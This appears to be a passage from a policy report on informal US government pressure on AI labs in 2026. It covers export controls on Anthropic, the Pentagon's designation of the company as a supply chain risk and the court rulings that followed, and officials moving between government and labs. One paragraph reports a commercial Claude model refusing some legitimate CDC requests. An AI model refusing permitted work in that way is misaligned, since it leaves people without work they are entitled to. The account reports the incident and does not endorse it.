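In an interview with Nolan (2026), *Microsoft’s Brad Smith on Washington’s AI policy*, Microsoft president Brad Smith said officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 off the market and used export controls when Anthropic refused. This matches Sacks's account. Smith thought the government was right to act on an urgent security risk, and that it used export controls because it had no other regulatory tool.

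This is only one case, and it concerned a model that was already on sale. A lab that refused to hand over an unreleased model might get only a few angry phone calls. But officials would know less about the model, and could be quicker to assume the worst if someone reported a flaw after its release.

Cooperation also does not guarantee that a lab will avoid restrictions. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 even though, according to the *Financial Times*'s sources, its own testers had approved the model. If those sources are right, Anthropic had already done most of what labs would do under the new framework. A lab may therefore gain little protection by volunteering at the start but risk a great deal by refusing a later request.

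How a lab refuses probably also matters. A lab could agree to tests but reject the government's views on its customers, or accept a short preview but set its own date for the public release. OpenAI took something close to this middle course when it complied but publicly objected to the process. No lab is publicly known to have released a new model against officials' advice, so it is still unclear how much freedom "voluntary" leaves labs.

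Semafor called the reviews "nominally voluntary", which seems fair for the most capable models. Reviews may well be truly voluntary for weaker models that officials have no reason to worry about.

### Complaints about inconsistency, and the government's answer

Smith complained mainly that the country now had "regulation without transparent or complete rules", which left businesses unable to plan. Nolan pointed out that Anthropic and OpenAI had gone through different processes within weeks, and that the government had published no standard for either. Anthropic received a binding order after its launch, while OpenAI received a request before launching.

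Part of that difference has an innocent explanation, which is that OpenAI showed officials its model early and accepted their request, so officials did not need to issue an order. But companies could not know in advance how officials would treat them. Chilson compared the threat of export controls to a sword hanging over every lab, and predicted that using them arbitrarily would make companies slow new releases.

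Other critics worried about favouritism. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, called the approach "a backdoor licensing regime". Without published criteria or a way to appeal, officials could favour one company's customers over another's, and the customers who lost out might never learn why.

Five Democratic senators took up these complaints in a letter before the August 4 meeting. Kirsten Gillibrand wrote it, and Chris Coons, Mark Kelly, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner also signed. They asked the administration to explain:

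- what standards it uses to judge that a model is a national security risk
- what legal authority supports its export-control orders
- which agencies make the decisions
- what a company can do if it disagrees.

They also asked how officials would avoid cutting off customers who posed no real risk, including allied users and the labs' own foreign employees.

The senators warned that sudden restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Gioino that companies choose Chinese models mainly because they are cheap and because engineers can download the weights and adapt them. He agreed that the administration's unpredictability made the problem worse, but said that China was unpredictable too and might one day deny foreigners its best models. The senators' economic argument is therefore weaker than their argument about fairness,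 which does not depend on what customers do.

The government's side of the argument comes mainly from an unnamed source who spoke to Axios about GPT-5.6. The source denied that the administration was suddenly becoming more heavy-handed. Officials stepped in, the source said, because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities and they wanted to be sure the company had adequate safeguards. "This is what's happening with models of that caliber," the source said.

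This is a convincing reason to test GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's own results support the comparison with Mythos. But it does not explain why the government had treated similar models differently. By May, tests by OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 almost as capable as Mythos. Yet Kahn reported that the government had scrutinised OpenAI's plans to give more partners GPT-5.5 less closely than Anthropic's plans for Mythos. Officials may still have been working out their approach in the spring, but with a published threshold, both companies would have known how the government would treat their models.

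## What happens when officials want fewer safeguards?

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop its last two limits on how the US military could use its Claude models. He used familiar methods (a private meeting, a deadline and a threat), but this time an official wanted a lab to have fewer safeguards.

The limits were part of Anthropic's usage policy, the conditions customers accept when they buy access. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's note for federal contractors, points out that AI vendors commonly have such policies. Anthropic's policy for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which broadly means using weapons that choose and attack targets without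 a human decision.

According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic could not enforce the two bans technically because it could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. The Pentagon was therefore demanding the removal of a contractual promise rather than a change to the software.

### From negotiation to ultimatum

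The Pentagon had accepted these limits for about two years. During that time it granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

The disagreement began in the autumn of 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Officials wanted permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief. On January 9, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

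At the February 24 meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", according to the company's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute. But Hegseth wanted an agreement by 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27. If Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the military, the military's partners and other agencies. Or Hegseth might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

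The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

On February 26, Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition.

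A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was ordering the supply chain designation and that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, the ban would have stopped a cloud company with a military contract from renting servers to Anthropic, even for civilian work.

Agencies with no part in the dispute obeyed within days. The government's personnel office blocked Claude, and State Department staff were told to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that his department was ending all use of the company's products.

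Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." That email makes it hard to believe that Michael saw Anthropic as an intolerable danger. The designation looks more like a threat meant to win the negotiation, though the talks still failed.

### The Pentagon's reasons

The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced the punishment. Michael warned that the military would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party" and that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation.

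Michael also cited an Anthropic executive's questioning of a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. According to press reports described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the January 3 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon had misunderstood the episode. Before the designation, Amodei had told officials that the company did not object to the contractor's use of Claude in the operation.

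In the lawsuit, Anthropic answered the claim about switching Claude off with evidence that it cannot reach, change or shut down a model once the military has installed it. The government did not rebut this evidence, and then argued that Anthropic might tamper with a future version before delivering it. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version before using it, but tests can miss behaviour that appears only in rare conditions, so this concern is harder to dismiss.

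### Two lawsuits with different results

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company filed two cases on March 9. It challenged one designation and the two social media directives before Lin in San Francisco. It challenged the other designation in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, because Congress gave only that court the power to review decisions under the second law.

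| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| March 26 | San Francisco | Temporarily blocked both directives and the first designation |
| April 8 | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the second designation but sped up the case |
| August 27 | San Francisco | Ruled against both directives and the first designation |
| September 25 | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the second designation by two votes to one |

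In April, the D.C. Circuit weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military technology during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final rulings differ partly because they involve different laws. The first law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Judge Lin found that Anthropic did not fit this definition, that officials had skipped required steps and that their stated reasons appeared to be a pretext.

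The second law, passed in 2018, covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it stops working as the government needs. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that good intentions are no defence because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using old versions for ever. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law.

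Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that the law concerns deception. In her view, Congress did not mean it to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes.

The two courts disagreed about motive. Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them, which would violate the First Amendment. Michael had complained in his memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the punishment came a day after Amodei's public statement. Katsas concluded the opposite, in a passage quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). He reasoned that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon gave it more work, and that Hegseth acted only when the company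 refused a contract term.

The timing cannot settle this disagreement, because Amodei criticised the demand and refused it in the same statement. Hegseth's ultimatum supports Katsas's view, because it came before the statement and made the contract term its condition. But a contract dispute does not explain why the housing finance regulator had to stop using Claude. The refusal probably explains why the Pentagon cut Anthropic off, and anger at the company's public stance helps explain why the punishment went so much further.

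Together, the rulings keep Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain but prevent the government from enforcing the wider bans. Both results could still change. After Lin's August decision, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government's earlier appeal against her March order was already on hold while the D.C. Circuit considered the case before it.

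On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the September ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive branch.

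### Who should decide what the military may do with a model?

The government's main argument is that voters choose the president and Congress writes the laws that limit the armed forces, while nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position in the case, puts the argument more moderately. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vital supplier keeping control over lawful military uses.

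According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said during the December talks that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the bans. A commander could hardly wait for a company to answer the phone during an attack. The D.C. Circuit's majority also worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

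This argument succeeds only if existing law restrains the military enough to make "lawful" a meaningful limit, and if Anthropic's restrictions pose a real risk to operations. There is little evidence of that risk. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident shows that a model's training or safeguards can obstruct legitimate government work, but it did not involve the special version that the military uses.

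Anthropic accepted that the government, not a private company, makes military decisions, but argued that it could still decide what to sell. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. It banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it considered the model too unreliable for a use where a mistake could be grave. It defended its surveillance ban by arguing that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that "existing law was not written to address".

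The reliability argument depends on Claude being as error-prone as Anthropic believes. The company knows its model well, but much of the evidence comes from its own testing, and the argument will weaken as models improve. The surveillance argument will get stronger, because a more capable model can monitor more people. But it holds only if the law has a real gap and a company is entitled to fill that gap by contract when Congress has not acted.

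Both sides' arguments also depend on whether the Pentagon can buy a suitable model elsewhere. If it can, Anthropic's refusal is an ordinary commercial decision and gives the company no veto. If it can't, Anthropic's terms limit what the military can do, and the government's complaint is much stronger. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which undermines his talk of a veto.

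The government's argument justifies choosing another supplier, and possibly keeping Claude out of military systems that contractors build. Katsas thought Hegseth could make a "clean break" without examining each contractor's use of Claude. But the argument does not justify banning Claude from civilian agencies or from contractors' unrelated business. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer said the government could simply not buy the model, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

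### What the Pentagon's other suppliers accepted

Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon with AI. Amodei told staff in an internal memo, which The Information published, that OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on a "safety layer", which he dismissed as "safety theater". His criticism is weak evidence about the deal's quality because he was describing a rival that had just gained from Anthropic's loss.

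Hegseth's January order to officials suggests that other labs' contracts contain the "any lawful use" wording, but it does not prove what each company signed. Hegseth also told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised the same concerns and would never hold a veto. However, employees of two of those vendors, OpenAI and Google, filed briefs supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in their personal capacities.

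Henderson warned that, under the majority's reading, whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or risk being called a national security threat itself. A lab that accepts broad terms today may therefore find it harder to add a restriction later, even if its own tests reveal a new danger.

### Buying power as a lever

Even Lin, who ruled against the Pentagon on most points, stressed that it was free to choose its suppliers. Officials can use that freedom to demand weaker limits as easily as stronger ones.

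The contract was the smaller part of the pressure on Anthropic. It was worth at most $200 million over two years, while the company estimated that it would lose "multiple billions of dollars" of revenue in 2026 alone if all the measures stood. Reuters later reported Anthropic as saying that it had already lost billions, but the court record gives the figure as a forecast. Anthropic had an obvious reason to emphasise the harm, but customers were concerned. More than 100 business customers contacted the company about the measures, and one partner switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

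An official label can also affect customers beyond its legal reach. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may find it simpler to drop Claude everywhere than to prove that it isn't used in military work.

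The Pentagon could have ended its relationship with Anthropic through ordinary procurement channels. Instead, according to the administrative law blog Notice & Comment, it invoked a rarely used law and labelled the company a national security risk. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Such an example would be aimed at other AI companies and contractors as much as at Anthropic.

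The pressure failed to change Anthropic's own policy. The company kept both bans despite a threat to far more revenue than the contract was worth. It told the court that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". A lab that cared only about expected costs would probably have agreed, so the same threat may work better on a company with weaker convictions.

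### How one dispute affects the next

Within weeks of the designation, other parts of the government were seeking Anthropic's help. The White House talks about Mythos took place in April, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use the model. One government office can evidently favour a lab with a valuable model while another fights it in court.

In June, the administration wanted tighter control over Anthropic's models and forced Fable 5 offline. Officials were worried about what people outside the government could do with the models, whereas in February they had objected to limits on the government's own use of a model. These positions can be consistent, since a government may want full access for itself and strong safeguards against others.

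Despite Sacks's denial, the first dispute may have influenced the second. The Pentagon's case against Anthropic had come to depend heavily on distrust of the company. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect, and Lin found that this distrust was the only remaining reason specific to Anthropic. Officials who already distrust a lab may see a minor flaw as concealment, when they would accept a rival's explanation for the same flaw.

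The same officials may also handle the next case. Michael leads the Super Intelligence Force's work on incident reporting, so Anthropic may have to report its worst failures through a system designed by Michael, who called the company a "hostile party" in March.

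## What changes when advisers move between government and the labs?

Dean Ball worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025 and joined OpenAI in July 2026. Collin Burns moved from Anthropic to CAISI, the government's testing centre, and was its director for only four days. Such moves between government and the industry it oversees are called the revolving door. They matter for informal pressure because the influence of a telephone request depends heavily on who makes it, what that person knows about the model and what they might want later.

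| Person | Earlier work | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | Founder of Craft Ventures, an investment firm | White House adviser on AI until March 2026, then co-chair of the president's science council |
| Sriram Krishnan | Partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm | White House adviser on AI, about to leave in June 2026 |
| Collin Burns | Researcher at Anthropic | Director of CAISI for four days in April 2026 |
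| Dean Ball | Adviser in the White House science office | OpenAI, from July 2026 |
| Chris Liddell | Deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term | Anthropic's board, from February 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor | Board of OpenAI's nonprofit, from September 2026 |
| Jade Leung | Governance work at OpenAI | Technology chief of Britain's AI Security Institute, and the prime minister's AI adviser from 2025 |
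| Matt Clifford | Co-founder of Entrepreneur First, an investor in start-ups | AI adviser to the British prime minister until mid-2025 |
| Rishi Sunak | British prime minister, 2022 to 2024 | Adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, from October 2025 |
| George Osborne | British finance minister, 2010 to 2016 | OpenAI, which announced the hire in December 2025 |

### Investors in the White House

Trump chose Sacks as adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in December 2024 (Lai and Lowenkron, 2024, *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar*). His firm, Craft Ventures, has invested in the weapons maker Anduril and the AI coding company Replit, according to the Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). The Revolving Door Project campaigns against corporate influence in government and is critical of Sacks, as the title shows.

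Sacks remained influential after leaving the White House job. A phone call from Sacks in May helped stop the first executive order on model testing, and in October the Super Intelligence Force put Sacks in charge of a study of AI risks. A month earlier, Sacks had suggested that fears about AI were overblown, saying "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

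Sacks, who leads the government's study of AI risks, also has close business partners campaigning for fewer rules on AI. *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm* (Hashim, 2026) reports that two of the three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that wants less regulation, are senior executives at Craft, Sacks's venture capital firm. The company filing does not show that Sacks runs the group.

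Krishnan came from Andreessen Horowitz, which has backed OpenAI and xAI. The firm's co-founder, Marc Andreessen, said in December 2024 that he was spending half his time at Trump's Florida home helping to pick staff and shape policy. The Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) presents Krishnan as one of Andreessen's picks, but the only evidence it gives is that Krishnan used to work for the firm.

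### Researchers and officials who changed sides

The administration chose Burns to run CAISI in April 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, and reversed the decision within days. Reports attributed the reversal to Burns's ties to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) described it more mildly as a change of plan, and a correction to the article withdrew the statement that Burns would leave the centre. Chris Fall took the job instead and resigned after three months. *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) noted that nobody had given a reason.

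Dean Ball helped shape the administration's early AI policy. He now leads Strategic Futures, a new OpenAI team that works on the company's policy for its most advanced models and on its internal governance, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI*. OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said the company and Ball would not always agree, "which is a good thing".

Ball's move to OpenAI soon caused trouble. He predicted that the administration would end up discouraging companies from using Chinese models by making it legally risky. Sacks asked whether Ball was promoting regulatory capture, in which a company gets the government to make rules that benefit it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Ball the AI industry's "supreme village idiot". Ball replied that his prediction was not an endorsement. Axios' *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean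 Ball* (2026) suggested that the quarrel could bring OpenAI more scrutiny. A former official's contacts can therefore be a liability, especially if the official keeps publishing opinions.

Liddell, who had held senior jobs at Microsoft and General Motors, joined Anthropic's board on February 13. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump’s first term* (2026) described the appointment in the context of Anthropic's public disagreements with Sacks, who had accused one of its founders of "fearmongering". Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, praised Liddell's experience in technology, public service and governance.

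The British moves follow a similar pattern. Clifford helped organise the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park and later wrote the government's plan for expanding the use of AI. Leung brought experience from a lab into the institute that tests labs' models. Sunak set up that institute as prime minister, and it has since tested models from Anthropic, one of the companies he now advises. At OpenAI, Osborne works with governments that want to build AI infrastructure.

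### How many former officials work in AI?

The best-known count covers only one direction and one party. The Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 people on August 3, 2026. Nine days later, the group's newsletter, *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026), put the total at over 100:

- 22 at OpenAI
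- 14 at Anthropic
- 9 at Meta
- 3 at Palantir, which sells data software to the military and other agencies.

Researchers at the group searched for former Biden officials who now work for AI companies or sit on their boards. They judged seniority from job titles and duties, and checked careers against professional biographies and government records. They counted chip makers, lobbying groups, consultants and investment firms as part of the industry, so the total is much larger than the number of former officials at AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic together account for 36 people, roughly a third of the total.

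The list is useful for finding individual cases. Katrina Mulligan, a former defence official, leads OpenAI's national security partnerships with the government. Joel Meyer, who set up the first AI task force at the Department of Homeland Security, runs Anthropic's work for civilian federal agencies. Both jobs involve selling to the government or working with it, so their government experience has obvious commercial value.

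But the list can't show how common such moves are, because it doesn't include the number of senior Biden officials who went elsewhere. The targeted search behind it may also have missed people with little public presence. Being on the list doesn't show whether someone was lenient with a future employer while in government. Most of those listed left government before the disputes of 2026 began.

The Revolving Door Project argues that a future Democratic administration should not give such people senior posts, particularly in AI policy or procurement. InfluenceWatch, a website run by a conservative research group, describes the project as part of a left-of-centre think tank, so its count of Biden officials is criticism from the left rather than from Republicans. The project also publishes critical profiles of Trump's advisers, but it has no comparable count of Trump officials, so its figures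 can't be used to tell which administration had closer ties to the labs.

Republicans cite the same careers in political attacks. On March 1, two days after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, Sacks posted that Biden's AI staff had gone to work for the company as soon as the administration ended. The post had nearly 60 million views, according to MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign site.

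### What American law allows

The main American rule on conflicts of interest is a criminal law, section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code. It bars officials from working on a particular matter that would affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, an outside employer or a company with which they are negotiating for a job. Particular matters include a contract with one lab or a rule aimed at one industry, but not a policy that affects the economy broadly.

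Sacks served as a special government employee, a temporary official who may keep outside work. An agency can use this status for someone it expects to work no more than 130 days in any 365-day period. The Revolving Door Project points out that Sacks stayed until March 2026, "well over 130 days after his appointment". The limit applies to days worked, so this does not prove a breach. Someone who works two and a half days a week can stay within it all year. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats asked Sacks how many days he had worked in the job.

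Section 208 also applies to temporary officials, but the person who appointed them can waive it by deciding in writing that the financial interest is too small to be likely to affect the official's integrity. Sacks sold some holdings and received waivers in 2025 for both cryptocurrency and AI. In *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself and His Friends*, The New York Times (2025) counted 708 technology investments that Sacks still had, at least 449 of them with ties to AI. Sacks's spokeswoman called the allegation of a conflict of interest false and said he had followed the ethics rules.

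Members of advisory councils can get a waiver on a different ground, that the government's need for their services outweighs the potential conflict. This makes sense for a council that needs experts who still work in their field. It is less reassuring for the science council, where the Revolving Door Project counts 12 of the 13 members as executives or venture capitalists with significant AI investments, because members who share a conflict are unlikely to correct one another.

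Under another rule, an official who left a company within the past year should normally stay out of contracts, cases and similar matters in which that company is a party, unless the agency gives permission. President Biden also made political appointees sign a stricter pledge, which Trump revoked in January 2025.

The rules on work after government are narrower than many people think:

- Former officials may never represent a company before the government on a specific contract or case they personally worked on.
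- For two years, they may not do so on specific matters that were under their responsibility in their last year.
- Senior officials may not lobby their old agency for one year, and the most senior officials face a two-year ban.

None of these rules stops an official from joining a lab the day after leaving office or from telling its staff in private how the White House makes decisions. The former official can also tell a colleague which official to call and let the colleague make the call.

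*Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026) reports that Clayton now holds the role. Unlike Sacks, Clayton is a full-time official whom the Senate had to confirm as director of national intelligence, and he cannot also run an investment firm. Sacks still has influence through the science council, so the stricter rules that apply to Clayton do not cover everyone with access.

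### The British rules

Britain relies less on criminal law. Ministers have to declare their interests and avoid conflicts under a code that the prime minister enforces. Former ministers must seek advice on any job they take within two years of leaving office, and normally may not lobby the government during that time.

The Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which then reviewed jobs taken by former ministers, warned in 2025 that people might reasonably think Sunak's appointments would give Microsoft and Anthropic unfair access and influence. It did not try to block the appointments, but it advised Sunak not to lobby the government for the companies until July 2026, two years after he left office. Sunak said the pay would go to charity. Osborne had left government nine years before joining OpenAI, so the rules did not apply to him.

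The committee had no power to punish anyone who ignored its advice. The government abolished it in October 2025 and gave its work on ministers to the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards. Ministers who seriously break the rules may now have to repay their severance money, a modest penalty for anyone who can earn far more at an AI company.

### Technical knowledge

People who have worked at a lab know how its models and safeguards function. If this knowledge is the main thing they bring into government, their demands would probably be better informed. They would be likely to ask for changes that engineers can make, allow enough time to make them, and treat equally dangerous models alike. Their demands could be stricter or milder than those of other officials, depending on what they find.

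Officials without this knowledge may set impossible deadlines, such as the 90 minutes they gave Anthropic to fix Fable 5. But the government already had experts at CAISI, and hiring more would not have helped much if nobody had to consult them.

Knowledge also moves from government to the labs. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) describes labs hiring from American intelligence agencies to protect themselves from foreign spies. This probably makes models safer, and it may also affect the companies' standing in Washington.

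Research on lobbying supports part of this view. Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi (2014), in *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know?*, examined whether American lobbyists offered expertise or connections. They identified a group of experts whom even politicians of the opposing party listened to. But they found that when politicians moved to committees on other subjects, the lobbyists who knew them switched subjects too, which an expert in one subject would have little reason to do. They also found that connections increased lobbyists' earnings more, and more consistently, than expertise did.

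### Personal access

A former official can get a lab's argument heard, and a former lab employee in government may answer an old colleague's call first. If these connections matter, the government would probably treat labs differently depending on whom they know, and a lab would probably lose its advantage when its contact leaves.

*Revolving Door Lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) tested this idea by comparing the revenue of lobbyists who had worked for a US senator before and after that senator left office. A lobbyist knows just as much about the law the day after the senator leaves, so a sudden fall in revenue should reflect the lost contact. Revenue fell by 24%, and the fall was immediate and lasting.

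The study measures what clients were willing to pay, so it does not show that the lobbyists changed any policy. It also concerns Congress, where hundreds of companies compete for a senator's time. The largest AI companies need intermediaries less. Andy Jassy of Amazon reached the treasury secretary within a day, and Sam Altman of OpenAI discussed GPT-5.6 directly with the commerce secretary. A small lab probably gains more than these companies do from hiring a former official.

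Access clearly mattered in May, when Sacks helped stop the executive order two months after leaving his White House job. Anthropic's experience was less encouraging, since Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company an ultimatum eleven days after Liddell joined its board. Anthropic's federal lobbying cost $3.53 million between January and June 2026, and the company paid a further $1.54 million to outside firms, including Ballard Partners, which has ties to Trump, according to the Revolving Door Project. OpenAI spent $2.22 million on federal lobbying and $660,000 on outside firms. Anthropic may have spent more because it was in more trouble, and nobody can know how it would have fared without the lobbying and the board appointment. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff who helped reopen contact with Anthropic in the spring, used to work for Ballard. That connection may have helped,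 but the risks of Mythos also gave her a reason to talk to the company.

### Shared assumptions

People who have spent years in the same circles often agree about what is dangerous and what is normal. Kwak (2014), in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, argues that financial regulators can adopt an industry's view of the world through status and social ties, even when they have nothing to gain from it. If this happens with AI, an official's demands would probably reflect the industry's view when dealing with any lab, including labs where the official has no friends or investments.

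Advisers may push labs in different directions depending on the professional circle they come from. Investors may see a delay as a cost and assume that an unsafe product will do badly in the market. Researchers from a lab that worries about catastrophe may ask for tests that their old employer already runs, which would be more expensive for its rivals. Both groups can be sincere, which makes the effect of their backgrounds very hard to measure.

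Jason Matheny held several senior technology posts in the Biden White House between March 2021 and June 2022, and has since run RAND, a large research organisation. According to a biography from ARLIS, a research laboratory at the University of Maryland, he had earlier directed a government agency for intelligence research and founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. In the White House, he hired Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy.

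The Washington Examiner obtained records of the arrangement for *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and research groups. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it every month.

Critics object to the source of CSET's funding. Between 2019 and 2021, it received $97 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in early 2021. Buchanan later helped design limits on advanced chip exports to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep such controls. In 2024, Senator Ted Cruz complained that experts hired this way might be shaping policy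 "to benefit their organizations’ funders and not the American people".

Buchanan answered that keeping America ahead of China in AI had been a goal throughout his career, that the job had complied with every ethics rule, and that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them.

The records do not show that Moskovitz or Anthropic influenced Buchanan's work. The government reimbursed the salary, and neither Matheny nor Buchanan had come from an AI lab. Anthropic was very young when they entered the White House, so its later support for chip controls is weak evidence that they designed the policy to benefit it. But Cruz was reasonable to worry about the range of advice. If one donor pays for much of the research on a subject, the government may hire several experts and still hear only one view. In 2025 Moskovitz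 moved the Anthropic stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to a charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, but no conflict-of-interest rule could stop advisers from thinking alike.

### Hope of a future job

An official who expects to work for a lab may avoid annoying it. If so, the official would make only mild demands of likely employers, especially shortly before leaving government, and would treat everyone else normally.

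*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies American patent examiners, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Law firms that represent inventors often hire them. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. They were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Other inventors later cited the resulting patents less often, a sign that the examiners had let weaker inventions through.

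Other officials can improve their job prospects by being tough. *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Kedia and colleagues, 2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission through 284 civil cases about misleading accounts. Lawyers who later joined private law firms had generally enforced the law more aggressively, probably because firms wanted people who had shown they could win. However, the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

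Counting later careers cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Bien and Prasad (2016) traced the doctors who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the Food and Drug Administration. Of the 26 who left the agency, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry. The study did not test whether those 15 had been easier on drug companies than their colleagues had been.

How the prospect of a job at an AI lab affects officials probably depends on their role. A tester at CAISI who finds a serious jailbreak proves a skill that every lab wants, so testers who hope to join a lab may test more rigorously. A political adviser has less technical skill to display and may appeal to a lab more as a friendly contact. People who specialise in the most powerful AI models also have only a handful of possible employers, far fewer than patent examiners or securities lawyers, so offending one is riskier.

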